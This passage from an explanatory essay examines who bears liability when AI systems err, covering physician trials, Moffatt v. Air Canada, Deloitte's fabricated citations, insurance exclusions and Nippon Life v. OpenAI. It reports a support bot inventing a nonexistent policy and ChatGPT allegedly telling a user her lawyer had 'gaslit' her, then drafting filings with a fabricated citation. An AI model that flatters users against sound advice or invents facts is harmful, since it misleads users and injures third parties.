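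The averages understate the harm because they include three cases with sound advice. If the physicians who received flawed advice did as well as the others on those three, they would have been wrong in about 38% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 9.5% for physicians with good advice. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch a model's mistakes should expect them to catch many but also miss a good number.

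This is stronger evidence than the trial of ChatGPT's one-line warning, because here the advice was wrong. But every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the training helped, and physicians without it might have done worse. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT. And a model that was wrong about half of the cases would be far less reliable than most hospitals would tolerate.

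Other experiments have had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy below baseline. It also cites evidence that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, which would explain why a misread scan is more dangerous than a fake citation.

Experience only partly protects professionals from following a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten scans, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were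 79.7% and 19.8%.

### Who answers to the patient

Under present rules, a patient harmed by a doctor who relied on a chatbot would normally sue the doctor or the hospital for negligence. The court would consider whether a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the mistake, and the patient could use the developer's warning to argue that a careful doctor would at least have checked. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for how they respond to its recommendations.

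The experiments complicate this because, if trained and experienced doctors commonly miss a certain kind of error, a doctor who missed it may have been no less careful than the profession generally. The patient could then lose the claim against the doctor, and would have to show that the hospital was careless in introducing the system or that the developer's product was defective. If a rushed doctor is still blamed for an error that few colleagues would have caught, that doctor is in Elish's moral crumple zone.

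Developers of medical products have a further defence in most American states. A drug company generally satisfies its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug, on the theory that the doctor will weigh the risk for each patient. The developer of a diagnostic system sold only to hospitals could argue, for the same reason, that warning doctors is enough. The argument is weaker for ChatGPT, because patients use it without a doctor. It also isn't a defence to a claim that the developer should have made the system safer. Courts have hardly begun to apply any of these rules to chatbots.

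### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Businesses that use chatbots to answer customers face a simpler problem, because they usually know the right answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that anyone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after travel.

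Moffatt paid full price for flights both ways and applied for a refund on November 17. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link to the correct page. The airline offered a $200 coupon but no refund.

The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

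Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct page did not excuse it, because the airline couldn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Rivers ordered the airline to pay Can$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The damages should have been $20 higher, because the decision adds up two of the ticket prices incorrectly.)

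Rivers ruled only that Air Canada hadn't proved its defence, because the airline said that its contract terms protected it but failed to submit them. The decision therefore doesn't establish that a business can't disclaim what its chatbot tells people, although it is often treated as proof of that. It doesn't mention any notice beside the chat that answers might be wrong. As Business Law Today acknowledges, it is also not a court decision, and it does not bind courts.

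Air Canada's chatbot may have been an older system with an outdated script, although *Courts to Companies*, from the payments-industry outlet PYMNTS, presents the false refund policy as the chatbot's fabrication. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as a small extension of earlier law on automated tools that companies had programmed in advance. If an airline is liable for a script it wrote, it would be odd for it to avoid liability by using software whose answers it can't predict.

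A visible warning might have changed the result, since it would have given Moffatt a reason to open the link. But a notice that "this chatbot can make mistakes" would not have explained why the airline got its own refund policy wrong. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from *Moffatt* and the lawyers' cases that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection, because tribunals look at how an organisation or professional checked the output.

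### Invented policies and invented references

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, had a similar problem in April 2025. According to PYMNTS, its support bot told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. The claim spread on Reddit and Hacker News before the company's co-founder, Michael Truell, could correct it. He later said that Cursor would label AI replies. Such a mistake can be expensive even without a lawsuit, because customers who believe the false policy can cancel.

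Deloitte's error in Australia was more like the lawyers'. The government had paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. After Deloitte's report came out in mid-2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version published in October disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. The firm repaid the final instalment of its fee.

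Both Deloitte and the government department said the errors did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. They may be right, but a reader can't easily tell which findings relied on the missing sources. In November 2025, journalists found citations to nonexistent papers in another Deloitte report, a health staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a few citations.

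The Australian refund was a commercial settlement, so it sets no legal rule. But it shows that such a client is paying for people who would know whether a model's answer was right. The department could have asked GPT-4o about welfare compliance itself for a few dollars, but it hired Deloitte instead. The developer's warning doesn't help a firm in that position, because the firm was the one being warned.

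### What a business can recover from the developer

Standard contracts make it difficult for a company that compensates a customer for a model's mistake to recover the money from the developer. In 2025, the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic made business customers responsible for evaluating output and capped most liability at what they had paid in the previous 12 months.

Suppose a furniture retailer pays a developer $60,000 a year for a model to run its customer service chatbot. The chatbot wrongly promises 2,000 buyers a refund of $150 each, and the retailer honours the promise, which costs it $300,000. If the developer had broken the contract, the retailer could recover at most $60,000. But unless the retailer had negotiated an accuracy guarantee, it may have no claim at all.

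Developers indemnify their business customers, but mainly against intellectual property claims. If a novelist sues a retailer because its chatbot's text copied a book, OpenAI or Anthropic will generally defend the case and pay the damages, provided the retailer did not cause the problem itself. They make no similar promise if the chatbot gets a fact wrong or defames somebody. OpenAI's business terms also require customers to indemnify OpenAI against certain claims over the applications they build with its models.

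The difference has a reasonable explanation. The retailer cannot know which books went into the training data, but it knows its own refund policy better than the developer does. The explanation is weaker for mistakes the retailer couldn't have anticipated, such as a false statement that a competitor sells dangerous cots. If the developer refuses to cover claims over such mistakes, the retailer must pay for a defect that only the developer can repair.

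Anthropic's commercial terms also required business customers to tell their own users not to rely on facts in the output without checking them. That warning might not satisfy someone who decides a case as Rivers did, because a retailer, for example, would be asking its customers to verify its own refund policy.

### What insurers exclude and sell

Insurance could cover some of the loss that contracts leave with the deployer. Many existing policies do not mention AI, so whether they cover losses from a hallucination depends on their general wording. Professional liability insurance usually covers negligent advice, which could include a consultant's failure to check a reference, but it commonly excludes fines and sanctions. Under such an exclusion, a lawyer penalized for fake citations would have to pay the penalty personally.

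Insurers began to limit this silent coverage in late 2025. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude liability from almost any use of AI by the insured business. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for the industry, made optional generative AI exclusions available for general liability insurance.

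General liability policies mostly cover injuries, property damage and certain harms to reputation. Verisk's exclusions could therefore leave the retailer uninsured if its chatbot defamed a competitor. They would matter less for the mistaken refunds, because those are a financial loss, which other kinds of policy would cover, if any did.

Insurers worry about AI errors partly because many businesses use the same few models. One careless accountant harms one firm's clients, and an insurer can spread that risk over thousands of accountants who made no mistake. But if a new version of a popular model gets a tax rule wrong, thousands of insured firms could make the same mistake at once.

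Other insurers have started to cover AI errors. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London launched cover for losses from AI hallucinations in May 2025 through a start-up called Armilla. The policy pays for court claims by customers or others harmed when an AI product underperforms. A single hallucination does not necessarily count as underperformance. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it, and gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy later falls from 95% to 85%. On those figures, the business would bear the risk of the original 5% error rate and be insured against the increase.

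Such a policy could put a number on the model's reliability, which a general warning doesn't do. An insurer that expects to pay for errors has to estimate how often they happen and can charge less to a business that checks its chatbot's answers. The market is young, and there is little public evidence on what these policies have paid out.

Regulators also expect some businesses that deploy models to manage the risk of errors themselves. FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, listed hallucinations as a compliance concern in its 2026 oversight report, so a broker that gives a client false information about a fund will probably find it hard to blame the model.

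### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A few lawsuits try to make the developer pay for harm caused when someone else passed on its model's error. The most unusual was brought by Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, which had never used the chatbot in question. Nippon had settled a disability claim by Graciela Dela Torre in January 2024, and she had given up any right to sue again. A year later, she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't.

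Kalish (2026) reports in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that Dela Torre allegedly uploaded her lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and pursued two lawsuits with more than 60 filings, which Nippon Life says ChatGPT wrote. The filings included a fabricated citation and unsupported accusations against one of the insurer's lawyers.

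Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a Chicago federal court on March 4, 2026. It claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court's procedures and practised law without a licence (Nippon Life, 2026). *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* (So, 2026) reports that the insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

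On October 29, 2025, after most of these events, OpenAI barred users from using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI said it hadn't changed how ChatGPT behaves, and quotes a lawyer who thinks the company wants to shift as much responsibility as it can to users. Nippon Life cites the change as evidence that the earlier terms permitted what Dela Torre did.

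In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a person and uses no legal knowledge or skill, that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself with whatever tools she liked, and that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's content as a substitute for professional advice. That agreement might defeat a claim by Dela Torre, but Nippon Life never accepted it, so OpenAI can use it only to argue that she was responsible for her own filings.

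Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT as widening access to justice while also describing it as software that predicts words. The two claims are compatible, since a tool can be useful without knowing or intending anything. Nippon Life's better reply is that the intention belongs to OpenAI, which trained the model. To win on the broken settlement, Nippon Life must still show that OpenAI knew about the contract and intentionally caused the breach. It relies on OpenAI's monitoring of chats, but scanning millions of conversations for abuse is weak evidence that anyone at the company knew about one woman's disability settlement.

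The claim of practising law without a licence depends less on anyone's state of mind. Kalish thinks that if a friend without a law licence had drafted the filings, the friend would plainly have broken Illinois law. A warning would be a poor defence to such a claim, because licensing laws exist to protect people from unqualified advisers, including those who admit they make mistakes. But Nippon Life sued under a statute written for unlicensed individuals rather than a 1917 Illinois law that forbids corporations to provide legal services. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a person may therefore be more successful than it should be.

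Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* attributes the failure in this case to product design, because the system had no firm limit between explaining the law and acting as someone's lawyer, rather than to a hallucination or a missing disclaimer. On that view, OpenAI could have made ChatGPT explain what a release of claims means but decline to draft a motion that contradicts one. People who have good claims but can't afford a lawyer would then lose help, along with those who have no case.

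Unlike in the cases where nobody checked, Dela Torre's lawyer had already given her the correct answer. OpenAI can argue that she ignored a specific warning from a professional, so its own notice could hardly have made a difference. Nippon Life can argue that ChatGPT turned her against the lawyer who had checked.

Both sides had filed their arguments on OpenAI's motion by early October 2026, and the judge had not yet ruled. If the motion ends the case, the insurer could still try to recover its legal costs from Dela Torre, who may not have $300,000.
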